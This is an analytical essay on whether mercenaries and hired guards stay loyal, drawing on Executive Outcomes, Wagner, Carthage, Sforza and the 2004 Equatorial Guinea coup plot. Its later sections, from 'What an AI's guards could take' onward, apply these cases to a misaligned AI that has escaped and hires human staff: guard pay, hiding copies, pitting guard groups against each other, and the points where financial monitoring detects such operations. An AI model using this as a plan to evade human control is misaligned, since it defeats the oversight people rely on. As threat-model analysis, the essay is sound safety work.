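People have long believed that those who fight for money will run once the danger becomes serious, because a future wage is worth nothing to a fighter who expects to die earning it. Machiavelli, who helped organize Florence's defenses around 1500, called mercenaries "gallant among friends, vile among enemies." Sean McFate argues in *Mercenaries and War* (2019) that Machiavelli simply managed them badly. Florence replaced its mercenaries with a citizen militia, which professional troops crushed in 1512.

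Wagner's death records are evidence against the belief. Of the 19,547 Wagner fighters who died in the battle for Bakhmut, about 2,400 were not convicts, so they weren't fighting to get out of prison. But they were mostly Russians fighting in Russia's war, so some may have gone for their country as well as the money. Hired forces in Africa and Syria are a better test, because most of the fighters had no stake in the country where they risked their lives.

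### Executive Outcomes in Angola and Sierra Leone

Executive Outcomes was a South African company founded by veterans of the apartheid-era army. Many came from 32 Battalion, a unit that had fought the MPLA's guerrillas in Angola and that South Africa disbanded by 1993. The company then worked for Angola's MPLA government, which meant that some of its men were paid by the movement they had once fought.

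Executive Outcomes' best-known fight in Angola was a two-month battle with the rebel group UNITA for the oil installation at Soyo. The company never had more than 500 people in the country, according to *Engagement of executive outcomes in Sierra Leone* (Maciąg, 2019), and two Angolan battalions it had trained fought beside it. Its admirers give it much of the credit for the ceasefire and peace agreement that followed, but its contribution is hard to judge because Angola's own army had about 100,000 soldiers.

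The company's contribution is easier to see in Sierra Leone, where the army barely functioned. By April 1995, Revolutionary United Front (RUF) rebels were fighting just outside the capital, Freetown. Executive Outcomes sent about 160 people against some 15,000 rebels. It had Mi-24 helicopter gunships, an armed transport helicopter that carried medics, two armored vehicles and heavy mortars.

Within ten days in May, the gunships and about 30 men on the ground lifted the siege and drove the rebels 126 kilometers into the interior. According to Maciąg, 2 contractors and 200 rebels were killed, and more than 1,000 rebels deserted. The company then cleared the Kono diamond fields in two days and destroyed the rebels' headquarters in December. The RUF agreed to a ceasefire in February 1996. When its leader pulled out of the peace process that October, another offensive forced the group to sign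 an accord in November.

The company kept fighting even though the government was months behind on paying it. A mining group with an interest in the diamonds had the money to cover the debt, so the contractors had good reason to expect their wages. They left in January 1997, and rebellious soldiers overthrew the government that May.

This is the clearest case of what a small hired force can achieve. It is weaker evidence about whether its members would have accepted heavy losses, because only two of the 160 died, or about 1 percent. The men could not have known beforehand that losses would be so low, and taking on an enemy with more than 90 times their numbers required some nerve. But the rebels were inexperienced and could not counter the helicopters, and the contractors probably realized this within days.

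### Four hours at Khasham

By McFate's account, 500 Wagner mercenaries with tanks and artillery advanced on about 30 American commandos at a gas plant near Khasham, in eastern Syria, on the night of 7 February 2018. Drones, fighter jets, bombers, gunships and attack helicopters struck the mercenaries, who "did not waver" and retreated only after four hours.

More detailed reports support part of this. The Independent's *The truth about the brutal four-hour battle*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says the attack began at about 10:30 p.m. The Americans spent the first 15 minutes phoning Russian officers to ask them to stop the attack, then fired warning shots. Air strikes followed for about three hours. Around 1 a.m. the attackers left their vehicles and moved toward the outpost on foot. They began to retreat an hour later. By then about 40 Americans were defending the plant,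 and none was hurt.

Three American soldiers who fought there gave a different account of the air attack to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. A single drone was overhead when the battle began, and it soon ran out of missiles. A surface-to-air missile system then kept American aircraft away until officials in Washington persuaded Russian officials to have it shut down. Ten tanks were advancing, one of them less than a kilometer away, when four Apache helicopters arrived and attacked for about 45 minutes. The Americans destroyed nine of the tanks and all six artillery pieces that night.

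The heaviest bombardment may therefore have lasted under an hour. The attackers may also have underestimated the danger for much of the night. One of the soldiers thought the attackers were walking up to the plant because they believed their artillery had already wiped out the defenders. They also seem to have lacked night vision, so many probably couldn't see how badly the battle was going.

The number of attackers who were hired is uncertain. The force included Syrian soldiers and militiamen, but American officials believed most of it was Russian mercenaries. Witnesses on the Syrian side told German journalists that no Russians took part in the advance. Documents in the New York Times investigation gave a death toll of 200 to 300, while Russian researchers who traced individual casualties estimated that 20 to 30 Russians had died.

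McFate's claim that the mercenaries did not waver is too strong for this evidence. But if the American account of who they were is right, hired men kept attacking after warning shots and air strikes, and some crossed open ground on foot toward machine guns. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that mercenaries run at the first real danger.

### Defeat and retreat in Mali

On 25 July 2024, Tuareg rebels ambushed a convoy of nearly 20 vehicles carrying Wagner fighters and Malian soldiers towards Tinzaouaten, a town on Mali's border with Algeria. A dust storm interrupted the fighting and gave the rebels time to bring in more people, over 1,000 in all by Wagner's count. The convoy was on low ground with little cover, and there were snipers above it. Two days later, jihadists ambushed the survivors as they tried to withdraw.

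New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported early estimates that 20 to 50 Wagner fighters had died in the battle in Mali, but the real number was higher. According to InternetUA's *Витік даних Росстату розкрив раніше невідомі втрати Росії в Малі* (2026), the Guardian analyzed leaked Russian death records and found that 70 Russians died in Mali on 27 July, all but one in the region where the battle took place. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) notes that France lost 59 soldiers in nearly a decade of operations in Mali, and suggests that Wagner had become overconfident after helping the Malian army retake the city of Kidal the previous November.

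Tinzaouaten was a serious military failure, but it provides little evidence of cowardice. Wagner claimed that its last three fighters kept shooting, but it had a commercial reason to say so. Videos showed that rebels had captured others alive. Men surrounded in a desert can only fight or surrender, so their behavior doesn't show whether they would have stayed if they could have left.

Russian fighters in Mali later did leave when they had the chance. By then the Russian Defense Ministry had replaced Wagner with its own Africa Corps. Rebels attacked Kidal on 25 April 2026, and the Russians had left by the next morning. The records list 43 Russian deaths across Mali on the day of the attack, but only six in Kidal. LB.ua (2026) relays a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that in July 2026 Africa Corps fighters abandoned Malian troops in an ambush and sent no air support, although they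 had drones and helicopters. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

Russian forces in Mali have also been fighting less often. ADF Magazine, citing ACLED, reports that battles involving them fell from 537 in 2024 to 402 in 2025, and then to about 24 incidents a month in early 2026. The private company Wagner had been more aggressive than Africa Corps, the state force that replaced it. Many of the fighters probably served in both, so the change may reflect their orders more than their courage. A client may not be able to tell whether a hired force pulled back because the men refused to fight or because their commander decided the position wasn't worth holding.

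Russia's deployment in Mali has continued even though leaked records show 349 Russian deaths there in three years. Lou Osbourn, an investigator who tracks Russian deployments, expects Russia to stay and puts the losses at more than 10 percent of the force, according to allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026). That is roughly 3 or 4 percent a year. Wagner lost a much larger share of its force in Ukraine, where 22,000 of its 78,000 fighters died, or 28 percent.

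### Contractors who left Iraq in 2004

Civilian contractors in Iraq behaved in very different ways in the spring of 2004, when the fighting suddenly got worse. On 31 March, insurgents killed four guards from the American company Blackwater in Fallujah. A few days later, other Blackwater guards helped fight off a militia attack on the occupation authority's headquarters in Najaf.

On 9 April insurgents attacked a fuel convoy west of Baghdad and killed six civilian drivers who worked for KBR, the American military's main logistics contractor. KBR suspended some of its convoys, and some drivers quit and went home. General Electric and Siemens, which were repairing power stations, stopped most of their work in Iraq that month.

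The guards in Najaf and the drivers on the road all worked for pay, but they had agreed to different jobs. Most of the guards were former soldiers who expected they might come under fire. The drivers had signed up to haul fuel in a country where the war was supposed to be nearly over. The drivers could also quit. A civilian driver who resigns usually loses only the job, whereas a soldier who abandons a convoy can face a court-martial.

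Despite these departures, Iraq still had about 180,000 contractors in 2007, according to figures Maciąg cites. By then at least 917 had died and more than 12,000 had been wounded. Companies could evidently keep finding people to take that risk, which for most jobs was much lower than a Wagner recruit's. But a driver who arrives next month can't help a base that runs out of fuel tonight. For a payer with one building to protect, losing its workers for a week could be as bad as losing them for good.

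### What the statistical studies measure

Famous battles tend to be spectacular victories or disasters, so they are a poor guide to how hired forces perform on average. Two statistical studies cover many wars. In a 2013 study that Maciąg draws on, Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski noted that a company paid to fight a war may gain from prolonging it. They measured how long African civil wars between 1990 and 2008 lasted. The major wars ended sooner when more companies were competing for the government's business, presumably because a company that prolonged the fighting could lose its contract to a rival.

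Ulrich Petersohn's study of weak states between 1990 and 2007 linked military companies' help with combat to more deaths in battle. The companies may have made their clients' armies more effective, but it is equally possible that governments hired them when a war was already escalating.

Both studies must account for the fact that governments don't hire companies at random. Sierra Leone, for example, hired Executive Outcomes because it was about to lose its capital. Suppose a company always raises a government's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, from 20 to 30 percent in hard wars and from 60 to 70 percent in easy ones. If 80 percent of the wars with companies are hard and 80 percent of the wars without them are easy, governments with companies win 38 percent of the time and the others win 52 percent. A simple comparison would then make companies look harmful, even though they improve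 the government's chances in every war.

The bias can also run in the other direction, because companies can turn down wars that look hopeless or clients who can't pay. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the size of the rebel force, but not for everything a company's managers knew when deciding whether to take the job.

Even with perfect adjustment, the length of a war and its death toll would not show whether hired fighters stayed at their posts. A company could shorten a war by training pilots, for example, without any of its own people coming under fire. The result on competition is more useful for judging what money can buy. It favors clients who can invite several companies to bid, which would be difficult for a payer that has to stay hidden.

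### Which advantages money can buy

The three battles differed in almost everything that might affect how well people fight.

| | Sierra Leone, 1995 | Khasham, 2018 | Tinzaouaten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers or convoy | Veterans of the same South African units | Wagner fighters with Syrian soldiers and militias | Wagner fighters with Malian soldiers |
| Help from the air | Gunships, and medics on a transport helicopter | No aircraft; missile defense for part of the battle | A helicopter sent for the wounded |
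| Enemy | About 15,000 inexperienced rebels | About 40 Americans with overwhelming air power | Over 1,000 rebels by Wagner's count, some on higher ground |
| Outcome | Siege lifted in ten days | Retreat after heavy losses | Convoy destroyed |

Executive Outcomes had nearly every advantage at once, so its success can't show which mattered most. We can still judge how easily a payer could get each one.

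An employer with money can get equipment and specialists fairly quickly. Executive Outcomes got its Ukrainian gunship crews from another company, Ibis Air. Medics are even easier to hire, and they probably improve morale a good deal, because a wounded man has less to fear if he expects a helicopter to evacuate him. In the earlier model, medical evacuation lowers c, the worker's cost of doing the job. But evacuation by helicopter also requires fuel, a place to land and a government's permission to fly.

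Expected pay is hard to provide because a fighter who may die has to trust the payer to look after his family, and he can't enforce that promise once he is dead. Wagner paid compensation to the families of more than 20,000 dead fighters, so later recruits had some reason to trust its promise. A new payer could put the money in a relative's account beforehand, but the recruit might then keep it and stay at home.

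An employer can choose which enemies its hired force fights, but it cannot pay to make them weak. Executive Outcomes also had allies that it could not simply have hired. Villagers who had suffered RUF atrocities told the company where the rebels were. The Kamajors, militias of local hunters who knew the jungle, received weapons and training from the company, but they fought to protect their own families from the RUF.

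Shared service and trusted officers take the longest to create. People who have been under fire together know who will panic and whose orders are worth following. Such ties can outlast the employer. Executive Outcomes closed in 1998, but McFate traces its alumni to later operations in Equatorial Guinea, Somalia and, in 2015, Nigeria, where he says mercenaries drove out Boko Haram within weeks after the army had failed for six years. (The group later resumed its attacks.)

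Wagner's assaults on Bakhmut suggest that a force can fight without much cohesion if it is willing to lose enough people. Wagner's convict recruits had six-month contracts and little time to bond as a unit. But they could earn pardons, the Russian army supported them, and Wagner reportedly executed some who ran away.

### Hiring a company or hiring strangers

A client who hires a company like Executive Outcomes gets people who already know each other. Sierra Leone's government contracted the company in April 1995, and the siege of Freetown was over by the end of May. That was too little time to find 160 strangers, test them and teach them to coordinate with helicopters. The company could act that quickly because most of its people came straight from the war in Angola.

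Such a company also solves much of the problem of telling good recruits from bad ones. Maciąg notes that the US Navy SEALs had only about 2,300 active members in 2004, which made it easier to check a veteran's record. A recruiter from that community can phone someone who served with the applicant. A payer who recruits online has only a profile and whatever the applicant chooses to say. The people who burned the Leyton warehouse were mostly friends of friends who happened to be available.

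Experienced soldiers can be hired in large numbers. According to McFate, the United Arab Emirates recruited 1,800 Latin American veterans for the war in Yemen at two to four times their old salaries. But the Emirates could offer them bases and the support of an army, and many had fought in similar drug wars at home.

Experienced people can also afford to turn down work. Former SEALs were earning more than $100,000 a year as contractors in 2004, and McFate has seen mercenaries refuse jobs for political reasons. He says some Americans will never work for Russia, China, Iran or a terrorist group. A company's managers would want to know who the client was and what the job was for before they risked their people, and if they refused, the payer would lose the whole force at once.

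A payer could instead hire veterans one at a time and form its own unit. It would need a place to train them, officers they would come to trust, and probably many months of wages before it had anything like the force that landed in Freetown. It would still not know whether they would stay until they came under fire.

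## When hired forces turn on the payer

Guards strong enough to protect a payer can also rob it. Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513, centers its case against mercenaries on this problem. It argues that an unskilled captain will lose the war, while an able one will pursue his own greatness by attacking either his employer or people the employer wanted left alone.

Machiavelli's example of the second danger is Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, who beat the Duke of Milan for Venice and then seemed to lose interest in the war. The Venetians doubted he would win anything more for them but were afraid to let him go, because he could have taken his skills to the enemy. They executed him in 1432.

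Historians reply that many captains served faithfully for years. Florence repeatedly rehired many of its captains. Bartolomeo Colleoni changed sides several times as a younger man but then commanded Venice's armies from 1455 until his death in 1475.

Machiavelli writes of John Hawkwood, the English captain whom Florence valued for his honesty, that "since he did not conquer his fidelity cannot be proved." This makes his theory of mercenaries very hard to refute, since any loyal captain can be dismissed as one who never had the chance to be disloyal. But he has a point, because an employer can learn little from twenty quiet years about what a captain will do when he could take the whole city.

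### Carthage's unpaid army, 241–237 BC

In 241 BC Carthage lost a long war with Rome over Sicily. It owed Rome a large indemnity and years of back pay to an army of Libyans, Iberians, Gauls and others. The main account of what followed is Polybius's *The Histories* (1922 translation), written about a century later.

The general Gesco sent the troops home from Sicily in small groups so that Carthage could pay each group and send it away before the next arrived. The government instead let them gather in the city, hoping that the assembled army would accept less than it was owed. When the soldiers became disorderly, Carthage gave each man a gold coin and moved them to the town of Sicca. It also made them take their families, who might have served as hostages.

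The hired soldiers were idle at Sicca and spent their time adding up what they were owed. After a Carthaginian general asked them to accept less, more than 20,000 of them marched to Tunis, close to the capital. The frightened government agreed to all their demands, so the soldiers asked for more, including the price of their dead horses.

Gesco finally arrived with the money and began paying the soldiers. By then two of their leaders had reasons to prevent a settlement. Spendius was a runaway Roman slave who expected torture and death if his master recovered him. Mathos, a Libyan, had led much of the unrest and feared that Carthage would punish him for it. He warned the other Libyans that once the foreigners had gone home, Carthage would punish them for what everyone had done. When some soldiers demanded the rest of their money, Gesco told them to ask their general Mathos for it, and they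 seized the pay chest and put Gesco in chains.

Libya's towns, which had paid crushing taxes during the war, joined the revolt. Carthage took more than three years to defeat it, with armed citizens, newly hired mercenaries and the cavalry of a Numidian chief who changed sides.

Late pay started the trouble, but the war broke out while Carthage was paying. Once the leaders had done things they expected to be executed for, money was no longer enough to satisfy them. Carthage had months of warning and could easily have fixed the problem at the start by following Gesco's plan. Each delay left it owing more money to a more organized opponent.

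### Francesco Sforza and Milan, 1447–1450

The Duke of Milan died in August 1447 without a legitimate heir. The citizens declared a republic and hired Francesco Sforza, the best-known captain in Italy, to fight their war with Venice. Sforza had married the late duke's daughter and hoped to become duke himself.

Milan got an early warning in the first months of the contract, when the nearby city of Pavia offered to submit to Sforza personally and he accepted. The republic disliked this but still needed him to fight the Venetians.

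Milan had hired Sforza to fight Venice, and he destroyed the Venetian army at Caravaggio on 15 September 1448. About a month later he made a deal with Venice, which agreed to help him take Milan in return for territory. He then turned his army on Milan and cut off the city's food. Venice grew alarmed at his success and made peace with Milan in 1449, but Sforza carried on alone. In February 1450 the starving citizens rioted against their government and let him in. He became duke the following month.

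Nothing suggests that Milan could have kept Sforza loyal by raising his wages. He stood to gain the state itself, which was worth more than any salary it could pay him. His timing also fits the problem of the last job. The victory at Caravaggio removed much of the republic's need for him, so he had less future employment to lose. It also left his army the strongest in the region.

The republic could have refused to give one man so large a command, but the Milanese would then have fought Venice with a smaller force and might have lost the city to Venice instead. After Pavia they had about a year's warning before the betrayal, but they could do little with it because they had nobody else to call on.

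### Wagner's march on Moscow, June 2023

Wagner's mutiny began as a quarrel between the group's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and the heads of the Russian military, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu and General Valery Gerasimov. For months Prigozhin had publicly accused them of withholding ammunition from his men. On 10 June 2023 the Defense Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused because signing would have ended Wagner's independence.

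On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin accused the army of firing missiles at a Wagner camp, which the ministry denied, and announced a "march of justice" to remove the two men. He claimed to have 25,000 fighters, but outside estimates were around 8,000. By morning Wagner held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of a million people, almost without a fight. Another column drove north through the Voronezh and Lipetsk regions. It shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing at least ten airmen, and Prigozhin said it came within 200 kilometers of Moscow.

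The Wagner Group's march on Moscow stopped on the evening of 24 June 2023, after Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a settlement. Russia would drop the mutiny charges, Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, would go to Belarus, and his fighters could follow him, join the army or go home. Wagner gave up its heavy weapons over the next few weeks. On 23 August Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's military commander, died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. Western officials suspected the Kremlin, which denied involvement.

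Prigozhin revolted because he had about three weeks' notice that Wagner would cease to exist in its old form, which left him little to lose by fighting his patron. Pay doesn't seem to have been the cause, since the Russian state was funding Wagner's wages and the fighters were mostly getting their money.

Prigozhin's public insults had given the Kremlin months of warning, and two weeks passed between the order and Wagner's march, but the Kremlin still lost a regional headquarters overnight. It recovered because it also had an air force, prosecutors who could bring or drop charges, and a friendly head of state to negotiate. A client whose only leverage was pay would have had nothing to offer Prigozhin or threaten him with, since he already expected to lose the contract.

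### Colombian veterans in Sudan and Haiti

Many of the retired Colombian soldiers who went to Sudan from 2024 thought they had signed up for something else. Colombian soldiers retire young on small pensions, and recruiters offered them up to six times their pensions, according to AFP's *From the Andes to Darfur*.

Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) traces how men were hired through A4SI, a Bogotá employment agency, apparently by Global Security Services Group, a company in Abu Dhabi. One veteran signed a one-year contract in August 2024 to guard oil facilities. The company's papers describe another recruit as a "security guard" in Libya, but an undated roster lists him as a driver in a combat platoon of 26 men. Both ended up in Darfur with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The United Arab Emirates, where the company is based, denies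 supporting either side in the war.

A man who called himself Héctor told the Colombian news site La Silla Vacía, in a report republished by Eritrea Focus, that he learned the truth about the job after flying from Abu Dhabi to Benghazi. There, men he took for Libyan soldiers collected everyone's passports and said the only way home was to finish the journey to the RSF. After several weeks in barracks, part of the group crossed the Sahara in pickup trucks. Héctor was soon fighting street to street in besieged El Fasher.

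He and three comrades who spoke to the site all asked to go home soon after they arrived. The recruiters had also failed to pay life insurance or the promised bonuses of $5,000 every two months. Héctor estimated that about 80 men had got out and 350 to 380 were still fighting, which would mean that nearly a fifth had left within a few months. More probably wanted to leave, since IntelliNews' *Colombian mercenaries trapped in Sudan's conflict* describes about 40 who could not. The way out was through an airport that the RSF controlled.

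The men who left hurt the organizers more by talking to journalists than by leaving. Despite having signed confidentiality agreements, they handed over commanders' names, the routes and video of the fighting. The organizers had to abandon the route through Libya, but they opened another through Somalia, replaced A4SI with a new agency called Fénix, and kept recruiting. In September 2026 a United Nations mission put the number of Colombians sent to Sudan at up to 2,000, according to EFE's *Misión de la ONU para Sudán revela despliegue en Sudán* (2026).

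Carthage and Milan had to guess when their soldiers might turn, but whoever wrote the false job descriptions knew from the start that the men would find out, and roughly when. The organizers did sometimes tell the truth. A second veteran interviewed by Human Rights Watch said the recruiters told him he was going to a war, and he went. But they would have lost some recruits by being honest. AFP spoke to a drone specialist who turned the job down after a friend warned him that he would probably end up in Sudan.

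In Haiti, hired men went ahead with an operation after learning its purpose. An American security company hired Colombian veterans who attacked the home of President Jovenel Moïse on 7 July 2021. One of them, Mario Palacios, pleaded guilty in the United States. By his account, described in JURIST's *Colombia national pleads guilty over role in assassination of Haitian president* (2023), he expected to guard a future president, learned in Haiti that the job was to "arrest" Moïse, and heard before the raid that the president was going to die. He entered the residence anyway. According to the Miami Herald, a leader of the Colombians testified that all 22 knew the purpose by 3 July.

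Other participants dispute this. The Colombians charged in Haiti say they were helping police carry out an arrest warrant, according to another Miami Herald report. The Republic reports that defense lawyers in the American case claimed men dressed as police had killed Moïse before the Colombians arrived. American juries have rejected the defendants' accounts. Newsroom America's *Federal Jury in Miami Convicts Fifth Defendant in Assassination of Haitian President* (2026) reports that the latest defendant convicted, Christian Sanon, had falsely claimed the backing of the US State Department. The verdicts don't settle what each Colombian knew, and 29 more people face charges.

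If Palacios's account is true, he learned about the job in stages, each somewhat worse than the last, while in a foreign country among armed colleagues. A worker in that position may find it safer to go along. The organizers in Sudan relied on similar pressure when they let men take the passports. A payer who deals with workers only by phone has no barracks to hold them in, and a caretaker in an ordinary town can drive home if he dislikes what he finds out.

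### What an AI's guards could take

A misaligned AI that lived on its own servers would depend on its guards more completely than Milan depended on Sforza. Milan had city walls, but the AI's hired staff would hold the door keys and could cut the power. A human ally who owned the building on the AI's behalf, as in Karnofsky's scenario, could seize control by changing the locks, without needing an army as Sforza did.

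Theft is the simplest danger. Suppose three caretakers each earn $80,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. If the job has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, each caretaker can expect to earn about $270,000 more in future by staying than by leaving. But if the three could sell the machines for $3 million, each would get $1 million. To make staying worth as much as stealing, the AI would have to pay each of them about $161,000 a year, roughly twice the original wage. These figures are invented, but the wage has to rise with the value of what the staff could steal.

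Most employers don't pay that much to prevent theft, because they can call the police. An AI working through a lawful company could call them too, but that would risk an investigation of the company itself. An AI in hiding couldn't call them, and its staff would know that. It could encrypt the data and keep the passwords to itself, so that thieves got only hardware. This would protect secrets and digital money, but the staff could still turn off the power.

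Extortion could cost the AI more than theft. A thief can sell a stolen server only once, but someone who knows what the server is for can demand money every month, because paying doesn't remove the knowledge. The AI would be willing to pay up to what its continued operation is worth to it, which might be everything it has if it has no copies elsewhere. Copies in other buildings would reduce this leverage, but each building would need its own caretakers, who could also extort the AI.

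Staff could also inform the authorities, or sell their inaction to somebody else. As with the bribes discussed earlier, a rival only has to offer more than the worker expects to gain by staying. Le Relief Haiti's *Assassination of Jovenel Moïse* reports an allegation that a former official paid Moïse's guards $110,000 to do nothing during the raid. The official has been accused but not convicted. If the allegation is true, a head of state with a police force and an army lost his protection for less than the middle estimate of a year's wages for two people.

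These risks grow as the guards become more capable. Three caretakers can sell the machines but cannot keep the police out. Fifty trained soldiers might hold the gate for some hours, but they could also dictate terms to the AI inside, both then and in the quiet months before. Machiavelli's dilemma would apply to the AI more fully than it did to the Florentines, because some of their captains preferred to conquer other cities.

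### Setting rival groups against each other

A payer can try to prevent this by hiring two groups that distrust each other, so that if one plans a theft, the other reports or stops it. Machiavelli thought something like this had protected Florence. The followers of another captain, Braccio da Montone, had always opposed Sforza's family, "so they watched each other." He attributed this to luck, but an employer could arrange it on purpose. An AI could also speak to every guard privately and compare their stories continuously, which no Florentine official had time to do.

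Carthage is the best test of whether differences among hired men keep them from uniting against their employer, because it hired men of many nations, few of whom shared a language. Polybius thought this practice made it harder for an army to conspire quickly. But once the men were angry, the lack of a common language made it almost impossible to reason with them or correct a rumor. They still united when they all had the same complaint against Carthage.

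Milan employed the brothers Francesco and Jacopo Piccinino, who had inherited Braccio's following and were old rivals of Sforza. After Sforza turned on the republic, the brothers joined him, but in 1449 they deserted him and returned to Milan. Their rivalry with Sforza didn't commit them to the Milanese, and the city fell despite their return.

The Wagner case is mixed. The army and Wagner disliked each other intensely, and the army's aircraft attacked the column. But few soldiers on the ground tried to stop it, and those in Rostov mostly let Wagner in. The rivalry had also produced the quarrel over ammunition, because two groups competing for one employer's money and favor will each suspect that the other is getting more.

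Still, rivalry between hired troops can help the payer. Carthage beat its mutineers partly with new mercenaries. But the payers that recovered also had power that didn't depend on hiring. Carthage had armed citizens, and the Russian state had its own forces and courts. These gave people who hadn't chosen a side, such as a guard deciding whether to report a plot, a reason to expect the payer to win. If the payer has no other force, the two hired groups can together decide who ends up in charge, and they may do better by splitting the proceeds than by fighting.

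The AI could offer guards a reward for reporting planned thefts. The reward would have to be worth more than the informer's share of the theft, and the informer would have to believe that the AI would still control its money afterwards. A generous reward would also give guards a reason to invent plots. Even when a report is true, someone still has to go into the building and stop the thieves. The AI could freeze their wages within a second, but that wouldn't deter people who were already taking its servers.

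Rival groups are more useful against small offenses than large ones. Two caretakers who work alternate shifts and don't know each other could each report a missing part or an unlocked door, since neither would gain much by covering for the other. Those reports could be enough to keep a server room running. The protection is weakest when the prize is large enough to share, because the workers then have a reason to collude.

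### Whether people would desert an AI more readily

There is no direct evidence on whether guards or fighters would be more likely to defect after learning that an AI was paying them. In all four main cases and in Haiti, the money came from people or governments.

The limited evidence comes from small, legal jobs. The TaskRabbit worker in 2023 suspected that the client was a robot but carried on with the job. Hundreds of thousands of people have registered on a site whose name makes clear that software may hire them. These people risked very little, and the TaskRabbit worker had been falsely told that the client was human, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a guard would feel about an AI that the authorities were trying to shut down.

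The Colombians' complaints offer a slightly better clue. They objected mainly that the job turned out to be a war and that the bonuses never came. A caretaker whose work matched its description and whose wages arrived on time might not care much who paid them. Some workers would still leave on principle, as some mercenaries refuse to work for particular governments, and people may feel less guilty about robbing a program than robbing a person.

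If the caretaker learned that the payer was a misaligned AI, they would also know that the building might be raided, that staying could mean prison, and that there was nobody to sue for unpaid wages. Each of these would make staying less attractive and a deal with a prosecutor more attractive, regardless of how the caretaker felt about AI.

Telling people at the start would avoid the shock. It would put off many applicants, but those who took the job would have less to discover later, like the veteran who knew he was going to a war. They would also know from their first day what they could threaten to reveal.

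## Where hired operations are discovered

People other than the workers can also expose an operation. A bank clerk may see the payments, a dealer sees the order for rifles, and an airport official sees who is on the plane. Each can notice something odd without knowing the plan, but only some of them have a legal duty to report it.

| Stage | Who can notice | Why they might report it |
|---|---|---|
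| Recruitment | People who turn the job down, their friends, job sites | Conscience, fear of prosecution or hope of a reward; usually no duty |
| Payment | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | A legal duty to check identities and report suspicions |
| Buying equipment | Dealers, shippers, export officials | Licenses they could lose, customs law |
| Travel | Pilots, air traffic controllers, border officers | Checking passengers and cargo is part of the job |
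| Assembly | Landlords, neighbors, local police | Worry about armed strangers; no duty for most civilians |
| The act | Victims, witnesses, emergency services | Immediate danger |
| Spending afterwards | Banks, relatives, sellers of cars and houses | A duty for banks and some dealers, envy or a reward for others |

Payment companies have the most detailed duties. In most large economies, a bank must identify its customers and the owners of any customer that is a company. It must also report suspicious transactions to a government financial intelligence unit without telling the customer. Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States, Britain and the European Union have similar duties. Under the travel rule, they must also send details identifying the payer and recipient with many transfers.

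Suspicious activity reports are often too slow or too vague to stop a crime. An American bank generally has 30 days to file one after it notices suspicious activity, while the Leyton warehouse fire was over in a night. The US Treasury's financial crime office received about 4.6 million of these reports in its 2023 fiscal year, so it can't have followed up most of them quickly. Banks also see who paid whom but rarely why. A monthly payment from a security company to a former soldier is usually a salary, so it doesn't look suspicious.

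### The plane in Harare, 2004

In 2003 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had helped create Executive Outcomes, began planning to overthrow Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea. The small African state had recently discovered oil, and *How Much Did Straw Know and When Did He Know It?* (Barnett, Bright and Smith, 2004) describes a plan to install the exiled politician Severo Moto and reward the backers with oil concessions. Moto denied any role.

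Mann's partner was Nick du Toit, a South African arms dealer. Du Toit recruited veterans of 32 Battalion, the unit that had supplied many of Executive Outcomes' men. Amnesty International's *A trial with too many flaws* (2005) reports the prosecution's claim that the recruits were to earn $3,000 a month. Du Toit also set up a fishing, farming and air transport company in Equatorial Guinea. Its main local shareholder was the president's brother, who was also the national chief of security.

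The plan began to leak in November 2003, four months before the flight. Two of du Toit's recruits told Johann Smith about it. Smith was a security analyst who had served in South Africa's special forces and sometimes advised Obiang. He says he emailed a warning in December to a Pentagon official and two contacts in British intelligence. He noted that the group had hired two fishing trawlers, although only one of its members had any experience at sea. In a second report in January, he predicted that the group would recruit 75 men and attack in mid-March.

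Crause Steyl, one of the plotters' pilots, says in Mail & Guardian's *Coup pilot* (2005) that the plotters knew from early December that their plan had leaked and that the South African authorities expected something. Mann and du Toit carried on because they thought South Africa would be happy to see Obiang go. At the end of January, Spanish newspapers printed rumors of a coup. In February, according to Barnett and colleagues, an oil executive allegedly stood up at a London meeting and said everyone knew South African mercenaries were about to stage a coup.

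Buying the weapons exposed the plotters to another government. Africa Confidential's *Mercenary fandango* (2004) reports that they paid $180,000 to Zimbabwe Defence Industries, a state-owned company, and that officers there appear to have duped them. A state-owned dealer has little to lose by informing on a customer, particularly one who has already paid. Chaskalson (2004), in *Kaunda and Others v President of the Republic of South Africa*, lists the charges against the plotters, which describe an order that included 61 assault rifles, 150 hand grenades and 45,000 rounds of rifle ammunition.

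On 7 March a Boeing 727 picked up 64 men in South Africa and landed in Harare, Zimbabwe, to collect the weapons. South Africa had already alerted the Zimbabweans. According to the indictment in Equatorial Guinea, the pilots denied they had passengers, which made the airport's security staff suspicious. They boarded the plane and arrested everyone before the cargo was loaded. Amnesty International counts 67 people arrested on the plane, including the pilots, and three more at the airport. The next day, soldiers and police in Equatorial Guinea arrested Du Toit and 14 others.

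The men on the plane said they were on their way to guard mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zimbabwe convicted most of them only of immigration offenses. Mann received seven years for trying to buy weapons, reduced to four on appeal. A court in Equatorial Guinea gave du Toit 34 years after a trial that Amnesty International's observers considered unfair, partly because it relied on confessions that defendants said officials had obtained by torture. JURIST's *South Africa court dismisses Equatorial Guinea coup plot charges* (2007) reports that a South African judge dismissed charges against eight of the men for lack of proof.

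Many details of the plan come from the Equatorial Guinean indictment, which Amnesty International found full of contradictions. The evidence that the plot leaked is better. *How South Africa stopped a coup* (Hosken and Ancer, 2004) quotes the South African president's spokesperson as saying that South Africa had informed Equatorial Guinea some time earlier. Nobody has established which leak reached South Africa first. It could have been the two recruits, the gossip or something that never became public. Polity's *Mystery plane left SA illegally* (2004) also mentions speculation that air traffic controllers had alerted Harare.

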